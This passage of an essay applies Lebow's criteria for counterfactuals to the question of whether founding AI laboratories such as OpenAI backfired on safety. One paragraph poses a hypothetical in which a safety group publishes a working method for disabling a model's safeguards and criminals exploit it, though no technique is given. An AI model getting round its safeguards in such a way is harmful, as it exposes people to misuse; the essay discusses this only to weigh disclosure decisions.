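No case earns the top grade, so the criteria may be too strict. Lebow would probably agree. He argues that rules tying counterfactuals to established laws and statistics are mostly unworkable or else exclude some of the most important uses of counterfactuals, including assessing policies. For example, some American conservatives say that making divorce harder would hold families together. Lebow saw a serious lack of data on this, because very tough national laws were unrealistic and a ban even more so, but he thought that working through either could still improve the debate. In his view, proof that a particular consequence would follow matters mainly when testing a theory.

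Lebow is right that people should keep asking whether founding OpenAI was a mistake, even if the question does poorly on the criteria. Working through the alternatives can reveal what someone's opinion depends on, such as how careful they think Google would have been. But people also use the answer to decide whether to found, fund or join the next laboratory, and for that purpose it has to be right about whether the founding did more good than harm. Lebow's own eight criteria can't establish this, since by his account they can weed out poor counterfactuals but not validate good ones.

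A backfire verdict can earn the top grade. Suppose a safety group publishes a working method for disabling a model's safeguards, and criminals use it the next day. Nobody else was close to finding the method, and the developer already knew about the weakness, so publishing it brought little benefit. The sum is then positive under any sensible weights. The weights matter much more for the founding of a laboratory, because its effects spread over decades and through the decisions of every rival.

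An undetermined verdict does not vindicate the people who made the decision. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the foundation that gave the grant, all expected to make AI safer. For them to be right, the benefits of their decisions must outweigh the harms, and the evidence supports that no better than it supports a backfire.
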